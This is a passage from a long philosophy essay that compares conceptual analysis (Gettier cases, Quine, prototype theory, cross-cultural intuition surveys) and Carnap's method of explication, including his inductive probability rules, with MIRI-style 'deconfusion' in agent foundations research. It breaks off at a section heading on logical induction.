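Philosophers have more often used intuitions as evidence than explained where they come from, above all in conceptual analysis, which tries to state what an existing concept amounts to. An analysis is usually a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, so a thing falls under the concept exactly when it meets all of them. Philosophers test the list by imagining cases and checking whether it gives the answer that seems right. The standard example is "A bachelor is an unmarried man", which counts the Pope as a bachelor even though he doesn't seem to be one.

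Conceptual analysis had a bad reputation at MIRI well before anyone there spoke of deconfusion. In *Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory*, Luke Muehlhauser (2011), who became the institute's executive director later that year, called the method a very bad habit of thought that leaves many people unable to do real work.

### The definition of knowledge

Philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief. On this account, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reasons for believing it. The last condition excludes lucky guesses.

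In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in a three-page paper. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of both facts. Smith's belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but nearly every philosopher who read the paper agreed that it is not knowledge, because he inferred it from the coins in Jones's pocket and the coins that make it true are in his own.

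The obvious response was to add a condition. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) reports that philosophers made dozens of proposals and that none won wide acceptance. Robert Nozick made one of the best-known proposals in 1981. He dropped justification and proposed that someone knows a truth if they believe it, would not believe it if it were false, and would still believe it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. Smith fails this test because, if he had nine coins in his pocket, his conclusion would be false and he would still believe it.

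In the comments on Muehlhauser's essay, one reader wrote that Nozick's definition "completely nails it". Another, Tyrrell McAllister, replied with a counterexample. A man has irrationally decided to believe everything in a certain book. Its author is a liar who invented almost all of it, but he cannot write falsely about the colour of his mother's socks on the day he was born. The book says they were blue, and they were. If they had been another colour, the book would have said so, and the man would not have believed they were blue. He meets all of Nozick's conditions, but he doesn't seem to know anything about the socks.

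McAllister also described a person who tosses a coin to decide whether to look under a cup. The coin lands heads, so they look and see a red ball. They surely know the ball is red, but they would not have believed it if the coin had landed tails. Nozick had foreseen cases like this and revised his definition to take account of the method a person uses, which here is looking. McAllister thought the man with the book was still a problem.

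Another commenter replied that believing whatever a book says is a bad method, even if it works for the socks. That seems right, but then we have to decide which method the man is using. He is both "believing this book", which goes wrong on almost every page, and "believing this book about socks", which never does. The reader who had admired Nozick's definition abandoned it and went back to calling "knowledge" a fuzzy word. Some professional philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski and Timothy Williamson, have concluded from decades of such exchanges that nobody can analyse knowledge.

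### Is a correct analysis informative?

Suppose somebody did find the right conditions. If "knowledge" means exactly the same as "belief that meets conditions A, B and C", then defining knowledge that way amounts to saying that knowledge is knowledge, which everybody already knew. An analysis therefore seems to be either trivial or wrong. This is the paradox of analysis, which C. H. Langford put to G. E. Moore in 1942.

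One reply is that people can follow a rule without being able to state it. English speakers say "big red ball" and not "red big ball", but few could explain why. If people use such a rule to decide what counts as knowledge, an analysis can tell them something new about what they already do. Another reply is to stop requiring the two sides of an analysis to have the same meaning, as Rudolf Carnap did when he proposed replacing inexact concepts with better ones.

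Conceptual analysis assumes a distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what the words mean, and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. Philosophers counted "all bachelors are unmarried" as analytic, and a successful analysis of knowledge would be analytic too. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), W. V. Quine argued that nobody had managed to explain this distinction.

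We might say that a sentence is analytic if swapping synonyms turns it into a truth of logic, as when "all bachelors are unmarried" becomes "all unmarried men are unmarried". This definition requires an account of what makes two expressions synonyms. Being able to swap them without ever turning a true sentence into a false one is not enough, because in a simple enough language "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" would pass that test. They fail it once the language includes the word "necessarily", since creatures with hearts necessarily have hearts but do not necessarily have kidneys. But Quine thought that nobody could understand "necessarily" in this sense without already understanding "analytic", so he considered the explanation circular.

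He also held that people test many beliefs together against experience. When a prediction fails, they can give up any of those beliefs, including one that used to look true by definition. "Atom" comes from a Greek word meaning "uncuttable", but physicists later split the atom. We could say that they learned something about atoms or that they changed the meaning of the word. If no fact settles which, there is also no sharp line between saying what "knowledge" means and stating a firm belief about knowledge.

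Paul Grice and Peter Strawson answered Quine in 1956 with two examples. If someone tells us that a neighbour's three-year-old understands advanced logic, we don't believe it, but we know what would convince us. If they tell us that the three-year-old is an adult, we don't know what they are claiming. Speakers largely agree on which new sentences belong with which example, so there is probably a real difference between the two kinds of sentence, even if every definition of it is circular. The failure to analyse knowledge gives this reply some support, because people understand "know" well enough without a definition, and the same may be true of "analytic".

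### Do concepts have definitions?

Muehlhauser's *Concepts Don't Work That Way* (2011) draws another objection from psychology. On the classical view, a concept in the mind consists of necessary and sufficient conditions. Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s led most psychologists to reject this view. According to prototype theory, which grew out of her work, people represent a category by the features typical of its members, and judge whether a new item belongs by how closely it matches those features.

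Rosch asked people to rate how typical items were of ten categories, and their ratings agreed almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). Typicality also affects how people think. They are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is, and they think a disease is more likely to spread to other birds if robins have it than if eagles do. In a 1978 experiment, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people to judge category membership on two occasions. People changed their answers 22 per cent of the time for borderline questions, such as whether an olive is a fruit, compared with less than 3 per cent for clear cases. Muehlhauser concluded that philosophers had not found what they were searching for because it does not exist.

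The typicality ratings are weaker evidence against exact definitions than they seem. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though the same people agree that a number is either odd or not. So a concept can have an exact definition even when some of its members seem more typical than others. The changes of mind about olives are better evidence because they concern membership rather than typicality.

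The first commenter on the essay thought Muehlhauser was attacking a straw man. A child draws circles for years before learning that a circle is the set of points at an equal distance from a centre, and the commenter argued that it would be silly to reject this definition because the child's brain does not use it. The commenter added that even a definition of "fish" that worked only 99 per cent of the time could correct someone who thought whales were fish. Muehlhauser replied that many analysts had taken concepts to be mental representations with this structure. He granted that others had not, and that precise definitions can be useful even if the classical view is false.

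Both of them have a point. Philosophers who only want a rule for sorting things in the world can ignore how the brain stores concepts. But those who escape the paradox of analysis by appealing to a hidden rule in people's heads are making a claim about psychology, and much of the evidence is against it.

### Do intuitions differ between cultures?

If philosophers rely on their own verdicts about Smith, it matters whether other people share them. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) gave short stories to undergraduates at Rutgers University and asked whether the character "really knows" something or "only believes" it. In one story, Bob thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He has not heard that a thief recently stole the Buick, or that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Of the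 Western students, 17 of 66 (26 per cent) said that Bob really knows, compared with 13 of 23 East Asian students (57 per cent) and 14 of 23 students of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi descent (61 per cent).

In another story, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his guesses about the temperature are always right, though he is unaware of this. 32 per cent of Western students and 12 per cent of East Asian students said that he knows the temperature. The difference was no longer significant when scientists sent by the elders of his community made the change, or when it affected everyone on an island. Social class seemed to matter as well. The researchers asked adults on the street about Jim, who believes on good evidence that nicotine alone does not cause cancer. Tobacco companies could have faked this evidence but did not. Half of those who had never been to college said that Jim's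 belief was knowledge, compared with 17 per cent of those who had.

Weinberg and colleagues focused mainly on philosophers who use intuitions to work out how people *ought* to form beliefs. If different groups have different intuitions, this method will set different standards for the rich and the poor, which they thought preposterous. They suggested asking who "we" are when a philosophy professor appeals to "our" intuitions.

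Muehlhauser repeated the figures for Bob and Jill in *Intuitions Aren't Shared That Way* (2012), but they have not held up. Two of the three groups had only 23 members each. The researchers had no prediction for the South Asian students and set their answers aside until the East Asian result made them curious. Kim and Yuan repeated the car story in 2015 and found no evidence of a cultural difference, according to *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. John Turri had earlier presented one of the 2001 Gettier stories in stages to 27 people in India, and 85 per cent of them denied that the character had knowledge.

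Machery and colleagues, including Stich, tested people in their own languages in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan. In one of their two Gettier stories, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late home, so he phones hospitals. Staff at one tell him they have admitted a Mary Jones, but that patient is a stranger with the same name. His wife is in a different hospital after a heart attack. Participants also read one story in which the character clearly has knowledge and one in which the character's belief is false.

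The final analysis covered 245 people, after the researchers excluded those who thought a character's belief was unjustified. Participants answered whether the character knows, and also chose between saying that the character knows and that the character only feels as if they know. On the second question, between 65 and 95 per cent of each national group denied that the character knew in the Gettier stories, and the countries did not differ significantly.

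The plain question produced a different result in India, where only about a third of the Bengali speakers denied knowledge. The researchers suspect this is because *jáná*, the usual Bengali word for "know", does not always distinguish knowing from believing. Some participants may also have chosen one of the two descriptions because it put the philosophers' verdict into words. But hardly any of the Bengali speakers denied knowledge in the clear case, so even on the plain question many of them treated Gettier cases as different from ordinary knowledge.

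The results suggest that people in all four countries have some concept that requires more than justified true belief. As Machery and colleagues point out, they do not show that it is the same concept everywhere. In *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey compared two types of Gettier case in three experiments, and some results differed between the two countries. Still, Knobe (2021) describes philosophical intuitions as surprisingly stable across demographic groups. One exception comes from the philosophy of language. Suppose that all John has heard about Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem, which a man called Schmidt really proved. When asked whom John refers to when he says "Gödel", East Asian participants have been more likely than Western ones to answer "Schmidt", and this difference has been replicated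 several times.

Some philosophers deny that the surveys could threaten their method. Ichikawa challenges the idea that traditional philosophy uses intuitions as evidence. A commenter on Muehlhauser's 2012 essay explained that, on a view of this sort, the evidence against the old definition is that Smith does not know, not that this *seems* so to somebody. In the same way, a chemist's evidence is that the litmus paper turned red, not that the chemist had an experience of red. This is a fair description of how philosophers argue, but it doesn't help them when someone else considers the same case and reports the opposite.

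### Jackson's and Chalmers's defences

Frank Jackson gave the best-known modern defence of analysis in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). If Tom says that by "right" he means "in accord with God's will", he can tell us which actions are right in his sense, but he addresses other people's question about what is right only if they mean the same thing. Jackson therefore begins with what ordinary people take for granted about morality, such as that intentional killing is normally wrong, or that someone who judges an act to be right usually has some desire to do it. On his account, rightness is whatever property satisfies these platitudes, or comes near enough. Allowing a near fit makes the account less fragile than a strict definition, since a few platitudes can be false without ruining it.

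Jackson also describes analysis more generally, as working out whether a story in one vocabulary makes a story in a more familiar vocabulary true. Physicists can describe every particle in a lake without using the word "water". To conclude from their description that the lake contains water, we also need to know what counts as water.

Chalmers, in *Eighteenth Excursus*, gives up definitions. He represents a concept as a function that takes a scenario, a full description of how the world might be, and returns the concept's extension in that scenario. Gettier's readers could tell that Smith lacked knowledge before they had a better definition. In principle, people could specify a whole concept by giving such a verdict for each scenario, even if no short formula summed up the verdicts. Chalmers thinks that neither Quine's arguments nor the failure of definitions undermines this ability. But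 he assumes ideal reflection. People who change their minds about olives give some reason to doubt that reflection would always produce a single answer, though the function could also return "borderline".

Chalmers defends conceptual analysis but says it matters less than its practitioners thought. In his view, it can settle what a word means, but seldom anything else. He would treat "What is belief?" much as he treats free will, by listing the jobs philosophers want belief to do, such as explaining people's actions, and finding out which mental states do each of them. He makes an exception for concepts like the mathematical notion of a limit. Analyzing that concept was an advance because mathematicians use limits to define continuity and derivatives.

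Williamson rejects the premise that philosophy depends on conceptual analysis. Philip Kitcher wrote in *What's the Use of Philosophy?* (2023) that analytic philosophers see the analysis of concepts as their central task, and Williamson replies that this is several decades out of date. Philosophers still argue from imaginary cases, but he says they often do so to test theories. Someone who asks whether it is right to turn a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five is usually testing a theory of what people should do, not a definition of "right". This defence protects philosophy from the charge that it is all about words, but it doesn't reduce philosophy's reliance on verdicts about cases.

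### Muehlhauser's case against philosophers

Muehlhauser's main complaint in 2011 was that conceptual analysis turns questions about the world into arguments over words. He imagined the two people from the falling-tree puzzle continuing their argument as philosophers. One points out that a microphone can record a "sound file" when nobody is listening, so sounds must be vibrations. The other describes aliens who have no ears but hear sounds in their heads, so sounds must be experiences.

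He thought much published philosophy was like this. Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) gives, by Muehlhauser's count, eight objections to the theory that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. Seven of them appeal to intuitions about the word "desire", including one about aliens who want the weather to be a certain way but are not disposed to do anything about it. Muehlhauser said anyone at his institute would lose patience within twenty seconds and stop using the word.

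A defender of philosophy objected in a long comment that defining a word takes it out of the debate by fixing its meaning, whereas an analysis tries to describe a concept that people already share, and so can be mistaken. The commenter also thought the argument about sound was a silly example, and asked for a philosophical argument that philosophers admire. Jackson's platitudes are the data that a moral theory has to explain, and without them there would be no subject to discuss. Muehlhauser had objected that people disagree about which platitudes matter and how much, so the debate would never end. That is a real difficulty, but anyone else who wants to say what people are asking when they ask what is right faces it too.

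Muehlhauser makes this point with the example of Alex, who wants to do the right thing but does not know what "right" means. An "austere" philosopher would refuse to answer until Alex defines the word. Muehlhauser prefers an "empathic" philosopher, who would help Alex work out what mental processes had produced the question. This would involve more cognitive science than Jackson uses, but both approaches start from what an ordinary person has in mind when they use a moral word.

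### Does deconfusion still rely on analysis?

Soares's discussion of what it means to reason about the real world has the same structure as the literature on knowledge. He tries two conditions. The ancient humans who knew no physics are a problem for the first, and the forest full of spirits is a problem for the second. Both times he assumes he already knows which systems reason about the real world and tests the condition against them, as Gettier did.

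Jackson's general description of conceptual analysis also fits deconfusion. Engineers can list every number inside a trained AI system. Soares wants to know when those numbers make it true that the system is aimed at something, and the answer depends partly on what people mean by "aimed".

Mathematics does not remove the need for such checks, as Shimi's warning about formal definitions implies. In the comments on Muehlhauser's 2011 essay, one reader proposed to dissolve Gettier's problem with probability theory by defining "knowledge" as any high probability that a person gives to something true. McAllister agreed that this works in one's own case, since anyone who has worked out how probable a claim is doesn't need to ask whether they know it. But when he asked about other people, this replacement for conceptual analysis met the usual kind of counterexample. Someone may give high probabilities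 to all sorts of things for no good reason and occasionally be right, and we would not want to say that they know those things.

Another commenter pointed to "actual cause", the idea that one particular event caused another. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it formally in a chapter of his book *Causality*. Other researchers found stories in which the definition gave the wrong answer, and a series of papers then proposed repairs.

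Deconfusion relies less on intuitions than analysis does, because its practitioners can overrule them. Cantor's definition of "same size" implies that there are as many even numbers as counting numbers, even though some counting numbers are not even. An analyst of the ordinary concept could have treated this as a counterexample. Mathematicians instead gave up the intuition that a whole is always larger than its parts, because Cantor's definition was consistent and let them prove a great deal. A researcher who works like this avoids the paradox of analysis, because they need not claim that the new concept means the same as the old one. They also don't have to show that the definition is true by virtue of meaning, so Quine's argument is little threat to the method. Both problems return for anyone who hopes, like the LessWrong commenter who disagreed with Shimi, that people will recognise the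 essence of the original concept in the finished definition.

The question of whose intuitions count is harder for deconfusion to avoid. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that philosophy courses either train students to share their teachers' intuitions or drive away those who don't. Later research that Machery and colleagues cite found that philosophers and other academics differ strikingly in their verdicts on Gettier cases. Agent foundations is a much smaller field than philosophy, and people join it partly because they find its questions compelling. If its researchers all feel that a certain formal object ought to exist, they may have noticed something about agents or picked up the feeling from one another. They could tell the difference if the object's definition proved useful in a way that didn't depend on the feeling, as Cantor's did.

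## How does Carnap's explication work?

Rudolf Carnap made usefulness an explicit test of a definition. He was a German philosopher who belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group that wanted to make philosophy more scientific. In the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described explication, a method of replacing an inexact concept (the explicandum) with a more exact and useful one (the explicatum). According to De Benedetto (2023), Carnap meant the rest of the book as an example of the method.

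Carnap thought that an explicandum has no single correct explicatum. Because the old concept is inexact, it does not settle where the new one should draw its boundaries, so an explicatum can only be better or worse for some purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of the astronomers who voted in 2006 for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto and kept the other eight. On Carnap's view, they chose a better concept rather than discovering that Pluto had never really been a planet.

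### Clarifying the explicandum

Explication has two stages. In the first, which is informal, the philosopher uses examples, counterexamples and rough synonyms to explain which concept they want to replace. Someone explicating "true" might say that they mean the word as it applies to sentences, roughly "accurate", and not as in "a true friend" or "a true democracy". They don't try to define the concept exactly, because a concept with an exact definition would not need explication. Brun (2015) points out in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that this stage starts with a word that may have several meanings and ends with one concept.

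People who skip this stage can argue for decades. Carnap thought this had happened with "probability", which has two meanings. The statistical probability of an event is how often it happens in the long run, and the inductive probability of a hypothesis is how strongly the available evidence supports it. In *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (1955), he describes someone who knows that a die is heavily loaded but does not know which face is more likely to come up. For this person, each face has an inductive probability of 1/6, because they have no reason to bet on one face over another. They also know that the faces will not come up equally often, so the statistical probabilities are not all 1/6. If they used one word for both, they would seem to contradict themselves.

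"Confirms" has a similar ambiguity, which Carnap missed at first. In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that some plausible principles about evidence imply that every statement confirms every other. Suppose we learn that it is raining in Paris. This seems to confirm the claim that it is raining in Paris *and* the Moon is made of cheese, since it establishes the first half of the claim. It also seems that whatever confirms a claim confirms anything that follows from it. The combined claim implies that the Moon is made of cheese, so rain in Paris would confirm that the Moon is made of cheese.

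The argument uses "confirms" in two senses, and neither makes both steps true. Evidence may make a claim more probable, or it may make the claim probable enough to pass some threshold, such as 90 per cent. In the first sense, the rain confirms the longer claim, but the principle about consequences is false, because the rain doesn't change the probability that the Moon is made of cheese. In the threshold sense, the principle is true, because a claim is never more probable than something it implies, but the rain doesn't bring the longer claim anywhere near 90 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, reports that he drew this distinction in a preface to the 1962 edition of his book and admitted that parts of the first edition had mixed up the two senses.

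Carnap thought the first stage was complete once other people could predict how the speaker would use the word in ordinary cases. Queloz, in *Explication or Amelioration?*, a paper for a special issue of *The Monist*, argues that this standard gives no guidance about what to improve and is biased towards exactness. Queloz would also use the first stage to find out which needs explain why people have the concept and reason with it as they do. This can show whether a feature such as vagueness is a flaw or worth keeping. Diplomats, for example, sometimes choose ambiguous wording on purpose, and if two governments can sign a treaty only because a phrase is unclear, making it exact would not help them.

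### The four criteria

In the second stage, the philosopher gives rules for using the explicatum. Ideally these amount to a definition, but Carnap also allowed looser rules. They use the vocabulary of the theory that needs the new concept, which may be a mathematical language or just a careful part of English. He judged an explicatum by four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

- Similarity. People can use the explicatum in place of the explicandum in the contexts that matter.
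- Exactness. The rules for using the explicatum are more exact than those for the explicandum.
- Fruitfulness. The explicatum allows people to state many general laws or prove many theorems.
- Simplicity. The explicatum's definition and the laws that use it are simple. Carnap used this only to choose between explicata that did well enough on the other three criteria.

These criteria can conflict, as Carnap's example of fish shows. People used to call whales fish, and that concept suited fishmongers well enough. Zoologists replaced it with a concept Carnap called *piscis*, which Brun simplifies to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". The new concept is less similar to the old one than it could have been, because it excludes whales, which had been clear cases of fish. But it is more fruitful, because cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates have far more in common with one another than with whales, so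 zoologists can make more true generalisations about them. Someone analysing the old concept would have treated the whale as a counterexample to the new definition.

An explicatum may need replacing later. Many biologists now prefer to group animals by descent, and a lungfish is more closely related to a human than to a trout, so any group containing the common ancestor of lungfish and trout, together with all its descendants, also contains humans. Österblom, in a 2025 doctoral thesis, describes explication as a repeatable process in which an adequate explicatum may later become an explicandum.

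Carnap's other main example is warmth, which people made more exact in steps. "Warm" sorts things into two groups and leaves many unclear cases. "Warmer than" puts things in order, and temperature gives each of them a number, which can differ even between things that feel the same. Here too, the more exact concept is less similar to the everyday one. On a cold morning, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one, though a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Physicists could have defined a quantity that matched the feeling better by including how fast a material draws heat from the hand, but they would have lost simple laws, such as the one that relates the volume of a gas to its temperature.

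Fruitfulness matters most in both examples, but it is hard to measure. Carnap wanted an explicatum to figure in many universal statements, and anyone can trivially produce more of those. If all fish have gills, then all fish have gills or wings, gills or wheels, and so on. Mark Pinder, following Philip Kitcher, would choose the criteria case by case. Erik Olsson would give substantial weight to all four of Carnap's criteria. Österblom thinks Carnap's notion of fruitfulness is inadequate but would rather revise the general list than abandon it.

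Pinder's approach easily explains why a zoologist and a fishmonger should want different concepts. Its weakness is that philosophers can choose criteria that their favourite definition already meets. A general list of criteria makes this harder, but only if someone can say what fruitfulness is.

### Carnap's explication of probability

Carnap's main project was to explicate inductive probability. His method starts by listing every state a simple world could be in. Suppose the world contains three individuals, a, b and c, and the language has one predicate, F, which might mean "is black". A *state description* specifies whether each individual is F, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 state descriptions. A *structure description* specifies only how many individuals are F. There are four of these, since the number can be three, two, one or none.

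We then give each state description a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the states in which it is true. The probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is the total weight of the states in which both are true, divided by the total weight of the states in which the evidence is true.

This leaves the choice of weights open. We could give each of the eight state descriptions a weight of 1/8. Or we could give each of the four structure descriptions a weight of 1/4 and divide it equally among the state descriptions that have that structure.

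| Which individuals are F | Equal weight on states | Equal weight on structures |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| a and b only | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| a and c only | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| b and c only | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| a only | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| b only | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| c only | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| none | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose we observe that a and b are both F. Only the first two states in the table are still possible, and c is F only in the first. With equal weight on states, the probability that c is F is 1/8 ÷ (1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2. It was 1/2 before we observed anything, and it would also be 1/2 if neither a nor b had been F.

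With equal weight on structures, the probability that c is F, given that the other two individuals are F, is 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4. The probability starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one F and 3/4 after two. If one of the first two individuals is F and the other is not, it is 1/2, and if neither is F, it is 1/4. These values differ because each structure's weight is divided equally among its states. All three individuals can be F in only one way, but exactly two can be F in three ways, so a state in which all the individuals are alike has three times the weight of a mixed state. Each F we observe therefore makes it more likely that the next individual is F.

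For a language with one predicate, if *r* of the *s* individuals observed so far are F, the next one is F with probability (*r* + 1)/(*s* + 2). After a hundred Fs in a row this is 101/102, or about 99 per cent, whereas giving equal weight to each state still yields 1/2.

### Why Carnap put equal weight on structures

In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), Carnap granted that giving every state equal weight seems at first as plausible as his own rule and is even simpler to define. Ludwig Wittgenstein and Charles Sanders Peirce had both proposed it. Carnap rejected it because it amounts to never letting past experience influence our expectations. He thought that only the consequences of his own rule, not its definition, could justify choosing it. Of his four criteria, similarity outweighed simplicity. Under equal weighting, observing a hundred black balls gives no evidence about the color of the next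 one, which makes the resulting concept of evidential support too unlike the one we started with.

Carnap's rule has its own problem, because its answers depend on the language. In the general version of his formula, the probability that the next individual is F is (*r* + *w*)/(*s* + *k*), where *k* is the number of kinds of individual that the language can distinguish and *w* is the number of those kinds that are F. With one predicate there are two kinds, F and not-F, so after two Fs we get (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4 as before. If we add an unrelated predicate G to the language, there are four kinds, two of which are F. The probability then falls to (2 + 2)/(2 + 4) = 2/3, even though we have observed nothing about G.

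Carnap knew about this problem. In 1955 he calculated that the probability of four unseen balls all being white is 1/5 if we divide the possible colours into blue and white, but 1/15 if we divide them into dark blue, light blue and white. He responded by allowing only one division in each context, the one that includes every property people can distinguish or want to distinguish. This makes the rule consistent, but how strongly the evidence supports a prediction still depends on distinctions that are irrelevant to the prediction.

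Nelson Goodman showed that the choice of predicates also matters. He invented the word "grue", which we can define as applying to green things first examined before 2100 and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. In a language with "grue" as its only predicate, Carnap's formula makes it very probable that the next emerald is grue, which means blue if the emerald is first examined in 2100. Carnap replied that the basic predicates should stand for simple qualities, so the formula works only after somebody has decided which qualities are simple.

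The principle of learning from experience does not single out Carnap's rule either, because infinitely many rules satisfy it, as he had found by 1952. For one predicate, if *r* of the *s* individuals observed so far are F, these rules give a probability of (*r* + *λ*/2)/(*s* + *λ*) that the next one is F, where a larger *λ* makes learning slower. Equal weight on structures corresponds to *λ* = 2. After two Fs, *λ* = 1 gives 5/6 and *λ* = 10 gives 7/12. As *λ* grows, the probability approaches 1/2, the result of putting equal weight on states. In 1950 Carnap still hoped to define a single measure of confirmation, but he came to regard the choice as practical, like the choice of a tool.

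Sznajder (2018), in *Inductive Logic as Explication*, reads Carnap's inductive logic as a versatile framework whose main function was not to discover objective logical relations. On that reading, ending up with many rules is not a failure, since an explicandum can have many good explicata. But it also means the framework doesn't give a single correct answer to how strongly drawing two black balls supports the prediction that the third will be black.

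Scientific laws raised a further difficulty. Suppose there is one predicate, F, and structures have equal weight. If we have observed *s* of *N* individuals and all were F, the probability that all *N* are F is (*s* + 1)/(*N* + 1). For a hundred observed out of a million, this is about 1 in 10,000. In an infinite world it is zero, however many we have observed. Yet scientists often describe laws as well confirmed.

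Carnap answered with the example of an engineer who is building a bridge and calls a law of mechanics "very reliable". In his view, the engineer is betting that this bridge, or perhaps any bridge built in the next thousand years, will not be an exception to the law, rather than that the law holds everywhere and for all time. The probability of such a limited prediction can be close to 1. This is probably right about engineers, but it doesn't satisfactorily answer a physicist's different question of how likely the law is to be true.

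### Does explication change the subject?

Peter Strawson made a similar complaint about explication in general. In a 1963 volume on Carnap's philosophy, he argued that typical philosophical problems are about concepts that people use outside science, and that trying to solve them by laying down rules for exact scientific concepts is "to change the subject". For example, we could give "free action" an exact definition, such as an action that nobody has threatened the agent into performing. Someone who worries that their whole life follows from the state of the universe before they were born would learn nothing about that worry from the definition. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's use of "free will".

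Strawson also thought that an explication can help with the original problem only if we can say how the new concept relates to the old one. This seems to require understanding the old concept well, and if we do, it is hard to see why we need the new one.

Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise from the vagueness and ambiguity of ordinary language. When we restate such a problem in a more exact language, it may disappear, and a clearer one may take its place. In the argument about rain in Paris, for example, once we separate the two senses of "confirms", we no longer need to explain how rain could be evidence about cheese.

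He also denied that there is a sharp line between everyday and scientific purposes. For example, if someone wants to help other people prepare for tomorrow's weather, saying what the temperature will probably be at noon is more useful than saying that it will probably be very hot. As Österblom notes, Carnap did not want philosophers to stop studying ordinary language, and hoped that this approach and explication could coexist or even cooperate.

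The weather example works because everybody knows what a forecast is for, and temperature serves that purpose better than "very hot". People's purpose in asking whether they are free is less obvious. Carnap was right that some questions should be dropped, but we can find out which ones only by looking closely at them as people originally ask them.

Carnap can more easily answer Strawson's point about understanding the old concept, because we can understand a concept well enough to recognise clear cases without knowing what to say about hard ones. If the explicatum matches our judgments about the clear cases, the result it gives in a hard case is some evidence about the original question, though not always strong evidence. For example, Cantor's pairing rule and the rule that a whole is larger than any of its parts both match our judgments about finite collections, but that doesn't show which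 rule to believe about infinite collections, where the two conflict.

More recent philosophers have asked when a concept can change without changing the subject. Herman Cappelen argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that topics are less fine-grained than extensions, so the set of things a word applies to can change while the topic stays the same. Suppose a sailor in 1700 and a biologist today both say that a certain lake has no fish in it. We would naturally report that they agree, even though the sailor's word "fish" applied to whales and the biologist's does not. Cappelen's claim seems right, but he offers no exact rule for how much a word's extension can change before the topic changes too.

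Sally Haslanger, whose ameliorative analysis asks what a concept should mean given our legitimate aims, holds instead that a revised concept can stay on topic if it keeps the central function of the old one. Staying on topic matters more when the new concept is for everyday use, as it often is in her work on gender and race. Dutilh Novaes argues in *Carnapian explication and ameliorative analysis* that Carnap's method also has this political side, since both methods can help reform society by improving everyday concepts.

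Haslanger's test gives sensible results for probability. One of the concept's main uses is deciding what to expect, and equal weight on structures can help with this, whereas equal weight on states is useless for learning from what we see. The test is harder to apply to free will, because that concept has several uses, including thinking about our own choices and deciding whom to blame. A new concept might be excellent for the first and no help with the second, so it would seem to change the subject to someone thinking about punishment but not to someone thinking about deliberation. This is a reason to find out what people need from a concept in the first stage, as Queloz recommends, before proposing a replacement.

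### How do the parts of explication match deconfusion?

Most parts of Carnap's method have a counterpart in deconfusion, particularly in Shimi's version, where the end product is a handle.

| Explication | Deconfusion | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the explicandum | Find where intuitions conflict or run out; stop using the disputed word | Good |
| Specify the explicatum | Make a handle | Partial |
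| Similarity | Argue that a definition captures the concept | Good |
| Exactness | Leave open exactly as much as the definition should | Good |
| Fruitfulness | Serve an application | Partial |
| Simplicity | No counterpart | None |
| No counterpart | Make a new language when clearer terms are missing | None |
| No counterpart | Explain why the question seemed to need an answer | None |

An explicatum only partly matches a handle, because Shimi requires much less of a handle than Carnap does of an explicatum. A list of representative examples can be a handle, but for Carnap such a list belongs to the first stage, and the philosopher still has to give rules for a new concept.

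Fruitfulness also differs from Shimi's requirement of an application. Carnap valued concepts that appear in many laws, which is closer to Soares's hope for concepts that match the natural divisions in the world. A definition could be exactly what one proposal for aligning AI needs without appearing in any general law. If philosophers follow Pinder and choose their criteria case by case, this difference mostly disappears.

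Neither Soares nor Shimi proposes simplicity as a test, though Soares admires how briefly Maxwell restated Faraday's discoveries.

The lack of a step for making new languages reflects a limit of explication that Brun points out. Carnap built whole languages himself, but his account of the method deals with one concept at a time and assumes a system of concepts already exists to put it in. Researchers in agent foundations often lack a settled system, so they may have to make one first. Carnap's account also moves only from explicandum to explicatum, though in practice people often try out a definition and then return to the old concept with a better idea of what they meant.

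Carnap's method also has no step for explaining why people were confused. Clarification sometimes explains this anyway. For example, once we see that "confirms" has two senses, we also see why the argument about the Moon looked valid. But an explicatum could do well on all four of Carnap's criteria and still leave people as puzzled as before about why they had asked the original question, in which case Yudkowsky would not count the question as dissolved.

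## Is logical induction an explication of probability?

Carnap's theory of probability can't describe somebody who is unsure about mathematics. In it, a logical truth holds in every state the world could be in, so its probability is always 1. Yet people say that a distant digit of π is probably not a 7, and this seems reasonable. Logical induction, MIRI's best-known formal result, is an attempt to define what such confidence should be like. It starts from an everyday way of talking and ends in a definition with theorems, so we can judge it by Carnap's criteria for an explicatum.

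### Why standard probability leaves no room for "probably"

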